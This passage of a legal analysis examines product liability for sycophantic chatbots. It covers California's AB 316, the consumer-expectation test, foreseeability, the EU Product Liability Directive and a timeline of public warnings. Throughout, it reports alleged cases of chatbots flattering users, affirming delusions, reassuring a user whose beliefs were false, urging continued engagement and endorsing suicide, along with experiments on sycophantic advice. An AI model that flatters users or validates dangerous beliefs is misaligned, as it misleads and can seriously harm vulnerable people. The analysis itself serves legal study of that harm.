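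Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that courts might read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved. An amendment in September 2025 clarified that defendants keep their other defences. A chatbot developer can still argue that:

- its chatbot's replies did not cause the injury
- it could not reasonably have foreseen the behaviour or the harm
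- the user, another company or some third party was partly or wholly at fault

AB 316 doesn't turn every learned behaviour into a design defect, so the plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case. A developer can't avoid responsibility by arguing that the model taught itself to flatter, but it can argue that nobody in 2024 could have known that a particular reward would produce flattery. The same expert testimony might support both arguments, so a judge may have to admit it on foreseeability and tell the jury not to use it for anything else.

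The act doesn't specify whether it covers conversations from before 2026, which matters for the suits that families filed against OpenAI in 2025. California statutes are normally not retroactive unless the Legislature makes them so, but plaintiffs can reply that a rule about what defendants may argue in court applies to any trial held after it took effect.

AB 316 may change little in practice, because developers have mostly relied on other defences. Ramakrishnan looked for cases in which a developer had answered a complaint about a model's dangerous behaviour by claiming that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The companies claimed instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. In its answer to the Raine family's complaint, OpenAI said that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. AB 316 still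 allows that defence, but the defence is hard to reconcile with any claim that the model's behaviour is not part of the product, since OpenAI would be relying on having examined and approved that behaviour.

According to Law360, OpenAI argues in the Florida State University litigation that it could not have known what the gunman planned. That argument concerns a person's actions, not the model's autonomy, so AB 316 would not block it even in a California court.

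## Applying the consumer-expectation test

If flattery is part of a chatbot's design, a court still has to decide whether it makes the design defective. The consumer-expectation test seems the simpler way for a plaintiff to prove a defect, because the plaintiff doesn't have to describe a better chatbot, and in California the developer can't respond with expert evidence that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Ayanian's *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* reports that Adam Raine's parents rely on this test in their suit against OpenAI. But California judges let a jury use the test only for some products and some accidents.

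### *Soule* and everyday experience

In January 1984 a Datsun skidded into the path of Terri Soule's Camaro on a damp California road. The impact tore loose the bracket that held her left front wheel, and the wheel collapsed backwards into the floor, breaking both her ankles. Soule blamed a bad weld and the design of the bracket and frame, while General Motors blamed the force of the crash. The jury heard experts on metallurgy, biomechanics and crash tests. Over General Motors' objection, the trial judge told the jurors that they could find a defect if the car was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The jury awarded Soule $1.65 million.

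In *Soule v. General Motors Corp.* (1994), the Supreme Court of California held that instructing the jury on the consumer-expectation test was a mistake, though a harmless one, because the lawyers had argued the case almost entirely on the experts' evidence. The court reserved the test for cases in which the "everyday experience of the product's users" shows that a design fell below minimum safety assumptions. Drivers know that a car shouldn't explode while idling at a stoplight, but they don't know how well its frame should survive an angled collision at a disputed speed, so jurors in a case like that have to weigh the design's risks against its benefits.

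The decision also means that when a product's minimum safety is common knowledge, an expert may not tell jurors what consumers should expect, but may still explain how the product failed and caused the injury. If the product has a specialised group of users whose expectations jurors don't share, an expert may be able to testify about what those users actually expect.

The California Court of Appeal's *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc.* (2026) shows the risk to plaintiffs of relying on the consumer-expectation test alone. Mallory Harcourt left the key fob in her four-day-old Tesla with a door open. Her two-year-old son climbed in, put the car into gear and drove it into her, fracturing her leg and pelvis. At trial she relied only on the consumer-expectation test, arguing that nobody expects a toddler to be able to drive a car. The court accepted that this might be true but ruled for Tesla. It reasoned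 that most product injuries are unexpected, so if surprise were enough, every product that injured someone would have a design defect. Harcourt also hadn't clearly identified the safety feature that ordinary drivers would expect. She had no claim left because she had abandoned the risk-benefit test.

The California Court of Appeal listed the situations in which the test has worked. One is a familiar safety device in a familiar setting, such as a grab bar on a city bus. A passenger thrown from her seat on a sharp turn got her claim about the grab bar to a jury with only her own account and photographs of the bus, without an expert. Another is an extreme malfunction, such as an exploding car. Courts have also allowed the test for airbags and for products that exposed people to asbestos in normal use. They have refused it for a drug's rare side effects, allergic reactions and the separation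 of tyre treads.

In California, the judge first decides whether the test applies. In a borderline case, according to the Judicial Council of California, the judge may leave that question to the jurors, who must then decide whether ordinary consumers can form reasonable minimum safety expectations about the product.

### *Aubin* and the maker's image

Florida uses the test more freely. William Aubin, the plaintiff in *Aubin v. Union Carbide*, supervised building work in the early 1970s and breathed dust from drywall compounds that contained the company's asbestos. He testified that he hadn't expected normal use of the compounds to release anything dangerous. Union Carbide had a special process for separating the fibres, but a juror didn't have to understand that process to decide whether Aubin's expectation was reasonable.

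Under the Florida Supreme Court's reasoning about the image a manufacturer creates for its product, a chatbot's advertising is evidence of how safe people expected the chatbot to be.

Florida's exception for a complex medical device could still help a developer, who could argue that a language model is at least as complex. However, people talk to a chatbot directly, without a surgeon in between, and form their own expectations of it.

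### Can jurors judge a conversation?

A plaintiff can argue that jurors don't need to understand reward models to apply the test, because they have all asked for advice and most have met someone who agrees with everything they say. An expert would explain reward models only to show why the chatbot flattered its user, and *Soule* permits that testimony. Some California courts have let jurors decide whether an airbag should have inflated, even though few drivers understand the technology.

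Asking a chatbot for advice is also becoming common. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys in which 30% of teenagers reported having "serious conversations" with an AI instead of a person, and nearly half of respondents under 30 had used AI for relationship advice.

The developer's best reply is that sycophancy is a matter of degree. Everyone wants a chatbot to agree with them when they are right, and most people want it to be tactful when they are wrong. Training a chatbot to contradict people more often may also make it contradict more people who are right. Jurors can't decide how much agreement is too much without comparing the two errors, agreeing with people who are wrong and contradicting people who are right, and that comparison belongs to the risk-benefit test. The developer can also cite Judge Kuhl's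 point in the social media cases that people use such a product for too many purposes to share one expectation of it.

New technology poses a further problem because people may not have settled expectations about it yet. A Daily Journal article makes this argument about self-driving cars, although the verdict form in *Hsu*, the case it discusses, used the consumer-expectation test.

I expect courts to divide these cases by how extreme the replies were. Jurors can judge a chatbot that praises a plainly dangerous plan, but they would need experts to judge one that is slightly too agreeable on average. Plaintiffs do best to describe sycophancy as a tendency across many conversations, because this shows that they are challenging a design and not an idea, but the consumer-expectation test requires a failure that jurors can recognise without statistics. A careful plaintiff would therefore plead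 both the consumer-expectation and risk-utility tests, and rely mainly on the transcript for the first.

### An adult with a general assistant

Suppose the man who stopped taking his blood-pressure tablets has a stroke after his chatbot congratulated him on listening to his body. The ordinary user here is an adult who asks a general assistant everyday questions. The use is foreseeable because people ask such assistants about their health.

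The minimum expectation has to be modest, so it can't include a correct diagnosis. But users can reasonably expect a chatbot not to praise someone for giving up a prescribed medicine, since even a neighbour with no medical training would probably tell that person to ring their doctor. The developer will say that everybody knows chatbots make mistakes, but this is a better excuse for getting a dosage wrong than for praising someone who gives up their medicine.

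If the chatbot had instead called his decision understandable and suggested he monitor his blood pressure, his claim would be much weaker under this test. Jurors would need a doctor to tell them how dangerous that reply was, and probably an engineer to tell them whether a more cautious chatbot would have been worse in other ways.

### A teenager with a companion app

A 15-year-old tells her favourite character on a companion app that she is spending the weekend with friends. The character replies that it can't bear to be alone and begs her to stay. If the company markets the app to teenagers, the ordinary user is a teenager, who may be less able than an adult to dismiss such a message. Older jurors may not know what teenagers expect from these apps, so a judge might allow expert evidence on that point.

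The user can't easily complain that the character was affectionate, because affection is what the app offers. Her claim is stronger if she says she didn't expect the character to compete with her friends. A jury can understand that difference without learning how chatbots are trained. The developer might answer that jealousy is part of a convincing romantic character and that she chose that character, but this argument would be stronger if she were 30.

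### A person developing delusions

Over several months, a man comes to believe that his employer is sending him coded messages through the radio, and his chatbot helps him decode them. The complaint in *Gavalas* alleges something similar about Gemini.

The developer will say that this man isn't an ordinary consumer, and that his illness resembles an allergic reaction, for which California courts have refused the test. The comparison is only partly right, because a patient with a latex allergy reacts unusually to the same glove everyone else receives, whereas the chatbot's replies to this man were themselves unusual. Jurors can ask what a reasonable person would expect a chatbot to do when *any* user says that the radio is sending him messages, and few would expect it to start decoding them.

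The consumer-expectation test is harder to apply if he told the chatbot early on that they were writing a spy novel and each reply was only slightly more credulous than the last. No single message would then be as obvious a failure as a car exploding at a stoplight. Jurors would have to decide how a chatbot should detect the change over thousands of messages. That question is closer to the one raised by the crash in *Soule* and better suited to the risk-benefit test.

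### Marketing, warnings and "this is AI" notices

A company that advertises a devoted companion creates different expectations from one that sells a coding tool. A company's public policies may matter too. OpenAI's Model Spec, which opposes sycophancy, could support a plaintiff's claim that users expected candour. But few users read such documents, so the advertisements and the app's own screens are likely to be better evidence.

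The chatbot's replies can also shape expectations. If the plaintiff asked whether the chatbot was only telling him what he wanted to hear, and it told him it was being completely honest, the transcript is evidence of how the product was portrayed to him.

Developers will point to their warnings. A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes lowers expectations about its accuracy, but users can't tell from it that the mistakes tend to favour their own opinions. Someone who knows that a bathroom scale is unreliable won't guess that it always reads low. A warning that "this chatbot may agree with you when you are wrong" would be more relevant, although a person in distress may not act on it.

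A notice that the user is talking to an AI has even less to do with flattery. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) argues that such notices don't stop people from forming emotional bonds with chatbots and may even deepen their trust. It cites an experiment in which some people still thought they were talking to a human after being told it was a chatbot. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the chatbot Eliza in the 1960s, was startled by how deeply its users became involved with it.

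Some of this evidence predates modern chatbots. It also supports a narrower point than a plaintiff may want. A user who falls in love with a companion he knows is a machine has not been misled about what it is. He would have to show that it was dangerous in a way the notice didn't reveal.

### Obvious dangers and wanted features

The Restatement's version of the test was meant to avoid treating products such as sugar, butter and liquor as defective, since everyone knows their risks. The Florida Supreme Court observed that manufacturers have sometimes asked for the consumer-expectation test for the same reason, in cases about tobacco or an obvious danger. A chatbot developer could similarly argue that consumers expect flattery, and the argument becomes easier to make as more newspapers report that chatbots flatter people.

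That would be perverse, because a defect would become more acceptable as it became better known. Florida and California both limit this problem. Florida doesn't treat an obvious danger as a complete defence to strict liability, and in California a design that meets consumers' expectations can still fail the risk-benefit test.

Consumers can also want a feature without knowing its danger. Someone who orders whisky wants alcohol and knows roughly what it does. Someone who asks a chatbot whether he was wrong to shout at his brother may enjoy hearing that he wasn't, but he may also believe the opinion is impartial. Researchers can test whether people can tell a pleasing answer from an impartial one.

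### The experiments on sycophantic advice

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the writer of each post did behave badly, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. In an example from The Decoder, someone asked about leaving rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins. The top human answer was that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

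The researchers then ran two experiments on how such answers affect people. In the first, 804 adults read one of four disputes taken from the forum and imagined themselves as the writer, whom forum users had judged to be in the wrong. Each participant saw an AI reply that either endorsed the writer's behaviour or criticised it.

In the second experiment, 800 adults discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot was GPT-4o with hidden instructions to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified. Participants then rated how far they had been in the right and whether they should apologise, make things better or change something about themselves. They also rated the AI.

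| Measure | Reading a dispute (804 people) | Discussing their own (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Quality of the AI's replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Trust in the AI's competence | 6% higher | 8% higher |
| Trust in the AI's morals | 6% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

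The table compares the average ratings from people who used the sycophantic chatbot with those from people who used the other one. On the seven-point scale, discussing a real conflict with the sycophantic chatbot raised people's belief that they were right by about one point and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by about half a point. The effects didn't vary detectably with age, personality or attitudes to AI. A warmer writing style made no difference to how people judged the dispute. The sycophantic chatbot also mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may partly explain the results.

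Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published an expanded study in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. It too found that one conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility.

These experiments are well designed, but a developer's lawyer could raise several good objections. The live experiment compared a flattering chatbot with one instructed to find fault. A balanced chatbot might have produced results in between, and people may have preferred the flattering chatbot partly because they disliked the critical one. The participants' own conflicts were deliberately ambiguous and low in stakes, so some participants may have been in the right. The researchers measured what people said they would do after one conversation, not what they did. Reluctance to apologise to a friend is also not an injury that product liability law compensates.

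### Do users notice?

Participants in the experiments described the sycophantic AI as "objective", "fair" or free of bias about as often as they described the other AI that way. The researchers based this on written comments and didn't ask participants directly whether the AI was flattering them, so some may have noticed the flattery without mentioning it.

In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) followed 18 American adults who already used general chatbots for emotional support. Most had started with practical tasks and drifted into personal ones. One said, "I don't think I actually realized it was happening" until a conversation upset them. But participants also described one-sided validation as a risk, and some kept using the chatbots anyway because therapy cost too much or they didn't want to burden their friends. The sample is far too small to show how common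 either reaction is.

Users can notice flattery when it is blatant, as their complaints about OpenAI's April 2025 update showed. Milder flattery may be harder to spot, particularly when users are discussing their own quarrels and the chatbot's agreement seems like good judgement.

Both sides can use the finding that people like sycophantic replies. A developer can argue that consumers compared the two kinds of chatbot and preferred the flattering one, so it can hardly have fallen short of their expectations. The plaintiff can answer that the consumers were rating its quality, not its safety, just as drivers can love a car without knowing that its fuel tank is badly placed. The plaintiff can add that consumers' higher trust in the flattering chatbot makes things worse, because they rely more on less reliable advice.

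The plaintiff's answer is risky in California, because the developer will say that if users can't recognise sycophancy, the subject is beyond everyday experience and *Soule* rules out the test. I think the plaintiff has the stronger argument. The Supreme Court of California asked what jurors could conclude when "fully apprised of the circumstances", and jurors who read the whole transcript will know things that the user didn't. Even so, California limits expert evidence under the consumer-expectation test, so experiments like these are more likely to reach a jury there under the risk-benefit test.

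### The European Union's version

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) uses a single test based on expectations. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts are to consider what the public at large is entitled to expect, not what the injured person expected. They take into account how the company presented the product, its foreseeable uses and the particular needs of the people it is meant for, which would matter for a companion app for teenagers. According to the directive's preamble, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

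Unlike *Soule*, the directive does not require a different test for complicated products. A European judge can consider expert evidence and safer designs in deciding what the public is entitled to expect. The phrase "entitled to" also makes it easier to treat a widely known flaw as a defect, because people can be entitled to better than they have learned to expect.

The directive requires courts to consider the effect of a product's ability to learn or acquire new features after its release. According to its preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm the behaviour causes. This makes it hard to argue that a chatbot's flattery isn't a design defect because nobody designed it. It is less clear whether a chatbot "learns" when its parameters stay fixed and only its stored memories of a user change, though a court could treat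 those memories as part of how the product works.

Personal injury under the directive includes medically recognised damage to psychological health, but not ordinary heartbreak or the loss of a friendship. A user with a diagnosed depressive illness could therefore claim without any physical injury, whereas many American states restrict claims for purely emotional harm.

European claimants also get help with evidence:

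- Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.
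- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant needs to show only that a defect is likely. The preamble mentions machine learning as an example of such complexity.

The company can rebut each presumption. American plaintiffs already have broad rights to an opponent's documents, so the disclosure rule is a bigger change in Europe than it would be in California. The presumption for complex products has no close American equivalent, though *Barker*'s shift in the burden of proof has a similar purpose.

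European courts will still have to separate a product from its content, because the directive covers software but not information. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper wasn't a defective product merely because it had printed harmful advice about treating pain with grated horseradish. A developer could compare its chatbot's reply about blood-pressure tablets to that advice. The claimant would answer, as in the United States, that the defect is the software's tendency to agree with its user.

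The new rules apply only to products released after 9 December 2026, so they don't cover the versions of ChatGPT in the American suits filed in 2025. They can cover an older chatbot if an update after that date modifies it substantially, because the directive treats the modified version as newly released.

Member states have until the same date to write the directive into national law. A directive doesn't by itself impose duties on private companies, so a claimant has to sue under the national act, and a lawyer needs to check that the country has passed one. If a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't rewrite it.

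## Deciding what the developer should have foreseen

Apart from the consumer-expectation test, which looks at what users expected of the chatbot, most routes to liability depend partly on what the company should have foreseen. Courts ask a more general question than whether the developer could have predicted the words its chatbot wrote to one user on one night, which nobody could have.

### Behaviour, injury and exact words

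Allan Brooks, an Ontario businessman who is suing OpenAI in California, asked ChatGPT in May 2025 to explain pi in simple terms. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint*, he came to believe over the following weeks that he had found a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting global payments, and ChatGPT named his theory "chronoarithmics". He alleges that he asked it for a reality check more than 50 times and that it reassured him every time.

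Lawyers can easily run together three questions about a case like this:

- Could OpenAI have foreseen the type of behaviour, a chatbot endorsing a user's false beliefs?
- Could it have foreseen the type of injury, a mental health crisis in such a user?
- Could it have foreseen the exact reply, such as the word "chronoarithmics"?

Nobody could have foreseen "chronoarithmics", but the law doesn't require a developer to foresee the exact form a harm will take. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone* (1983), a car crashed into a phone booth near a busy Los Angeles street and injured the man inside. The phone company could not have predicted that particular crash. The California Supreme Court still let the case go to a jury, because jurors could find it foreseeable that a car might hit a booth in that spot, where one had already hit an earlier booth.

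A negligence plaintiff must show that the company should have foreseen the type of behaviour, the type of injury, and the link between them. A company that foresees flattery may foresee only that some users will become overconfident about their poetry. The plaintiff has to show that a reasonable company would also have expected flattery to seriously harm someone.

The parties will spend much of their argument on how broadly to describe the injury. Almost any injury would be foreseeable if described as "harm from a chatbot", but none would be if described as narrowly as "a delusion about number theory". A fair description of the injury Brooks claims is serious psychological harm to a user whose distorted beliefs the chatbot affirms. If that kind of harm was foreseeable, the company is generally liable for its full extent, even if the plaintiff was unusually fragile.

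### Foreseeable risks and hindsight

Section 2(b) of the Third Restatement covers only "foreseeable risks of harm", so a company isn't liable for a risk that nobody could have foreseen. According to its official commentary, foreseeability is rarely in dispute for mechanical products, because engineers know how machines injure people. It matters more for drugs and chemicals, whose effects may surprise everyone. A chatbot is closer to a drug than to a machine in this respect.

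The commentary also treats a company as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed, so a developer can't defend itself by saying it never tested for flattery. FindLaw's *Documenting A Manufacturer's Design Process* describes a case in which an Ingersoll-Rand manager testified that the company had not tested additional safety features on a machine and called such testing a "complete waste of time". The court found that the misuse that caused the injury was reasonably foreseeable and held that the company had done too little about it.

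In a California strict liability claim, the product's use must be foreseeable under both of *Barker*'s tests, but the danger may not have to be, because *Barker* lets jurors judge a design with hindsight. Under the state's risk-benefit instruction, jurors consider whether a safer design was feasible at the time of manufacture, but the instruction does not tie the gravity or likelihood of the harm to that time.

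The California Supreme Court has made exceptions for prescription drugs and, in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), for warnings. In those cases, a company is liable only for dangers that it knew about or that the best science of the time could have revealed. The court has not made the same exception for the design of ordinary products, and it is still unclear how far jurors may hold a company to knowledge that didn't yet exist.

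Page, a law professor writing about litigation over asbestos and the drug DES, defended strict liability for unknown dangers shared by every unit of a product. Using hindsight this way seems unfair, since nobody can take precautions against an unknown danger, but he thought it would give manufacturers a modest incentive to improve safety and would satisfy consumers' justified expectations. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* likewise traces California's doctrine to the idea that manufacturers need a reason to anticipate dangers. The incentive argument is fairly strong for chatbots, because developers are better placed than anyone else to study how their models behave.

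### The state of the art

Lawyers use "state of the art" to mean either what experts knew about a danger or what engineers could have done about it. In design cases, a Florida statute requires the jury to consider the scientific and technical knowledge that existed when the company made the product, not when the injury happened. A developer sued there could argue that research published after a version's release is irrelevant to whether that version was defective.

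The state of the art is what developers could have known, which is different from industry custom, or what they usually did. If no developer tested for flattery in 2023, that shows only the custom. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held an asbestos manufacturer to the knowledge of an expert in its field and expected it to keep up with new research. By that standard, a developer is expected to know about a published paper on sycophancy even if nobody there read it.

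The European Union's new directive has a similar defence for defects that no one could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. But the relevant period includes the time the product remained within the manufacturer's control, so a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can't rely only on what was known on the release date. Member states may also limit the defence.

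### Foreseeable misuse

A developer may argue that the user misused the chatbot by treating it as a therapist or talking to it all night. Fischer (1979) explains that misuse usually matters because it shows the product wasn't defective. If a chair collapses when someone uses it to prop up a car, the collapse doesn't show that the chair was badly designed.

According to In Compliance's *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?*, the Second Restatement imposed no liability for injuries from "excessive use" or "over-consumption", and its commentary gives the example of a child who becomes ill from eating too much candy. Under the Third Restatement, the test is instead whether the use was reasonably foreseeable.

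Heavy use is hard to call misuse if the product encourages it. Brooks alleges that he spent more than 300 hours on ChatGPT in 21 days, and that it kept asking him follow-up questions and urged him to buy a subscription so that they could continue. This alleged encouragement weakens any comparison OpenAI could make between Brooks and the child with the candy, because candy doesn't prompt a child to eat more.

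A company will also struggle to argue that an ordinary use was unforeseeable if it has invited people to use its product in any way they like. *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (Garcia, 2025) reports that Noam Shazeer, a founder of Character.AI, said in a 2023 podcast that the company wanted to "let people use it however they want".

*The Misuse of Product Misuse* (2019) contrasts safety regulators, who may try to prevent foreseeable misuse before anyone is hurt, with courts, which have tended to limit or deny recovery after an injury. In California, misuse is a complete defence only if it was the sole cause of the harm and was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. Foreseeable misuse can still reduce damages. OpenAI has raised misuse in *Raine*, where the issue overlaps with the dispute over causation.

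### Which date counts

*Restatement (Third) of Torts and Design Defectiveness in American Products Liability Law* notes that the Third Restatement's rules on design cover defects that exist at the time of sale or distribution. That date is easy to identify for a lathe, which leaves the factory once, but a developer may change its chatbot several times during the months that a single user talks to it.

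Suppose a company releases a chatbot in January and updates the model in March. In April, researchers show that the March version endorses delusions. A user starts talking to it in May and has a breakdown in June.

Using the January release date makes little sense, because the user never talked to that version. It would also let a company defend itself for years by pointing to what it hadn't known at release. Using the June injury date for everything would judge the March decision as if the company already had April's research, and would make the design claim depend on when each user happened to get hurt.

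The best approach is to judge each version by what the company should have known when it deployed it, and to assess separately the decision to keep it running. In the example, the company might not have been negligent in March, but it would have to explain why it was still serving the same model in June. In a strict liability claim, a California jury might still consider the April research because of *Barker*'s hindsight rule.

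Not every update should reset the date at which foreseeability is judged. Changing the reward or adding memory might affect how much the chatbot flatters users, but changing the colour of a button would not. A plaintiff therefore needs the developer's records of which version answered each message and what had changed since the previous version.

American courts have not settled this question for chatbots, but the EU's directive is clearer. If the manufacturer keeps control of a product after putting it on the market, the court considers the safety people were entitled to expect when the product left that control. If a chatbot never leaves the manufacturer's control, the court could consider the safety people were entitled to expect up to the time of the injury.

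### Duties after release

A company can also be liable for what it does after it learns of a danger. Under section 10 of the Third Restatement, a seller must warn customers after the sale if a reasonable seller would do so. That depends on whether:

- the seller knows, or should know, of a substantial risk of harm
- it can identify the users, who are probably unaware of the risk
- it can reach them with a warning that they can act on
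- the risk is serious enough to justify the effort

These conditions rarely excuse a chatbot developer, which can put a message on every user's screen within hours, though they often excuse a company that sold lawn mowers for cash twenty years ago. The hardest condition to meet is that users can act on the warning, because someone who already believes his chatbot has revealed a secret to him may dismiss a notice not to trust it.

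The Third Restatement is more cautious about recalls, imposing liability for failing to recall a product only if a law or regulator required the recall, or if the company started one and carried it out carelessly. California also lets a plaintiff argue that a reasonable manufacturer would have recalled or retrofitted the product. Replacing a chatbot is much cheaper than recalling a car, as OpenAI's April 2025 rollback showed, so waiting is harder to justify.

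User complaints are an important source of notice. Brooks alleges that he emailed OpenAI's support staff after his crisis, and that an agent eventually replied that his experience "highlights a critical failure in the safeguards". His report is more useful to someone injured later by the same version, because OpenAI had received it by then. It can't show what OpenAI knew before Brooks himself was hurt.

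### What was public, and when

A court needs a dated record, because a warning published after a release can't show what the developer should have known at that release.

- **1966 to 1976.** Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA in 1966. Ten years later he wrote that even brief use could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".
- **October 2020.** The French company Nabla reported that a medical chatbot it had built on OpenAI's GPT-3 had told a pretend patient to go ahead with suicide.
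- **December 2021.** Researchers at Google DeepMind listed the risks of language models. They warned that people might rely too much on human-like systems and trust them with private thoughts.
- **December 2022.** Perez and colleagues published their finding that language models agree with users' stated opinions. Separately, Laestadius and colleagues published a study of 582 Reddit posts about Replika, a companion app, and described mental health harms linked to emotional dependence on it.
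- **February 2023.** Replika's maker removed erotic conversation from the app. Many users grieved as though they had lost a partner, and moderators of a Reddit forum posted links to suicide-prevention services.
- **March 2023.** A Belgian newspaper reported that a man had died by suicide after weeks of conversation with a chatbot on an app called Chai.
- **August 2023.** The Danish psychiatrist Søren Østergaard suggested in a medical journal that chatbots could fuel delusions in people prone to psychosis. *The New York Times* reported that Google's safety experts had warned executives the previous December about users becoming too attached to chatbots.
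- **October 2023.** Sharma and colleagues published their study of sycophancy. A British court sentenced Jaswant Singh Chail, who had planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II and whose Replika companion had encouraged him.
- **August 2024.** OpenAI published its system card for GPT-4o, with a passage on emotional reliance.
- **April and May 2025.** OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o sycophantic.

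These items differ in how much they prove. Weizenbaum used "delusional thinking" to mean that people believed a simple program understood them, not that they became psychotic. Replika's users grieved when the chatbot's affection stopped, which shows how strong such bonds can be but not that flattery is harmful. Østergaard predicted the injury quite precisely but proposed a different cause. He thought the tension between a chatbot's realism and the user's knowledge that it is a machine might fuel delusions.

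The Belgian and British cases are closer to the current lawsuits, because in both a chatbot reportedly went along with a disturbed person's plans. But each was a single incident, and neither involved a general assistant like ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* is valuable to plaintiffs because the defendant wrote it. During early testing, OpenAI saw users send the model messages that suggested a bond, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought the messages seemed benign but wanted to know how such effects might develop over longer periods. It also recognised that a model that remembers details about its user creates "the potential for over-reliance and dependence", and said it would study this further.

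The card is dated 8 August 2024, almost three months after GPT-4o's release on 13 May, so it doesn't show what was public at launch. But if the testing it describes took place before 13 May, OpenAI knew about the bonding at release. A plaintiff should ask for the dates of those tests, particularly since the card also covers voice features that came out later. The passage is about attachment and doesn't mention flattery, delusions or suicide.

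### Warnings inside the companies

Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI received much more specific warnings. The Associated Press reported in November 2025 that plaintiffs in seven new suits accused the company of releasing GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. Brooks, a plaintiff in one of them, alleges that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sped up the launch and bypassed safety protocols. According to National Law Review, plaintiffs in the coordinated San Francisco cases also allege that OpenAI did not adequately test the effects of ChatGPT's "sycophantic design".

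*The Washington Post* reported in July 2024, citing employees, that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into a single week, which supports this account's claim that the launch was rushed. The report gives less support to the claim that there was a warning about flattery, because those tests concerned catastrophic dangers such as biological weapons.

The staff discussions of sycophancy that OpenAI acknowledged after the April 2025 update are stronger evidence, though the company didn't say when they began. *The New York Times* reported in November 2025 that Altman and other leaders had received a wave of strange emails that March from people having extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the newspaper that the emails alerted the company to behaviour it hadn't seen before. His statement supports the argument that OpenAI couldn't have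 foreseen the behaviour at the May 2024 release, but weakens that argument for every version it served after March 2025, including the one Brooks used.

The coordinated cases do not appear to have made public any document from before May 2024 in which an employee warned about flattery in GPT-4o. Without one, the allegation of specific internal warnings at launch remains unproven.

Complaints can also overstate what a defendant knew. In his complaint, Brooks claims that OpenAI's "own research" found that sycophantic AI makes people less willing to repair their relationships. The wording matches a study by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, university researchers who published it in October 2025, months after his crisis. That study is not evidence of what OpenAI knew when he was using ChatGPT.

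The allegations against Google concern an earlier period. Anderson Kill, a law firm, reports that families accuse Google of providing money and computing power to Character.AI despite known risks. The reported December 2022 warning to Google's executives gives that claim some support, but the parties in *Garcia* settled before a jury could consider what Google knew.

### Three release dates

A developer who released a companion app in autumn 2022 could plainly have foreseen that users would become attached to it, because attachment was the app's purpose. The developer could also have read years of posts by Replika users about their dependence, and Nabla's test had shown that a language model might endorse suicide. But newspapers had not yet reported a death linked to such an app, and the main research on sycophancy had not yet appeared. I think a plaintiff could show that emotional harm was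 foreseeable, especially if the company let teenagers use the app. It would be harder to show that suicide was foreseeable, though a jury could reasonably expect anyone offering devoted companionship to lonely people to consider that risk.

When GPT-4o launched in May 2024, researchers had already published good evidence that preference-trained chatbots flatter people. Attachment was foreseeable too. On launch day, Altman posted the word "her", the title of a film about a man who falls in love with an AI. But a jury could decide either way on whether severe injury was foreseeable. The Belgian death, the Chail case and Østergaard's article were all public, but they were isolated warnings, and most people used the product for work and homework.

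No court has yet decided what the developer of an engagement-seeking chatbot should have foreseen. In *Raine*, the plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT's design made their son's death reasonably foreseeable. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that the court had not resolved duty, defect or causation.

The developer of a model released in late 2026 can no longer argue that injuries to vulnerable users were unforeseeable. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of mania or psychosis, and that 0.15%, or about 1.2 million, had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning. These estimates show that OpenAI knew many vulnerable people were using ChatGPT, though they don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's illness.

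Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states point to whistleblowers and other internal watchdogs as evidence that the company should have known of the dangers. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states also accuse OpenAI of violating consumer protection laws by failing to disclose known risks. These are allegations, but a company that has received them can't later deny having notice.

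OpenAI responded that it had introduced parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users. A developer in this position will argue about whether its safeguards were adequate. It could still claim that it did not foresee a new kind of harm, for example if a model trained to be less affectionate drove distressed users away from help.

### The defence's best case

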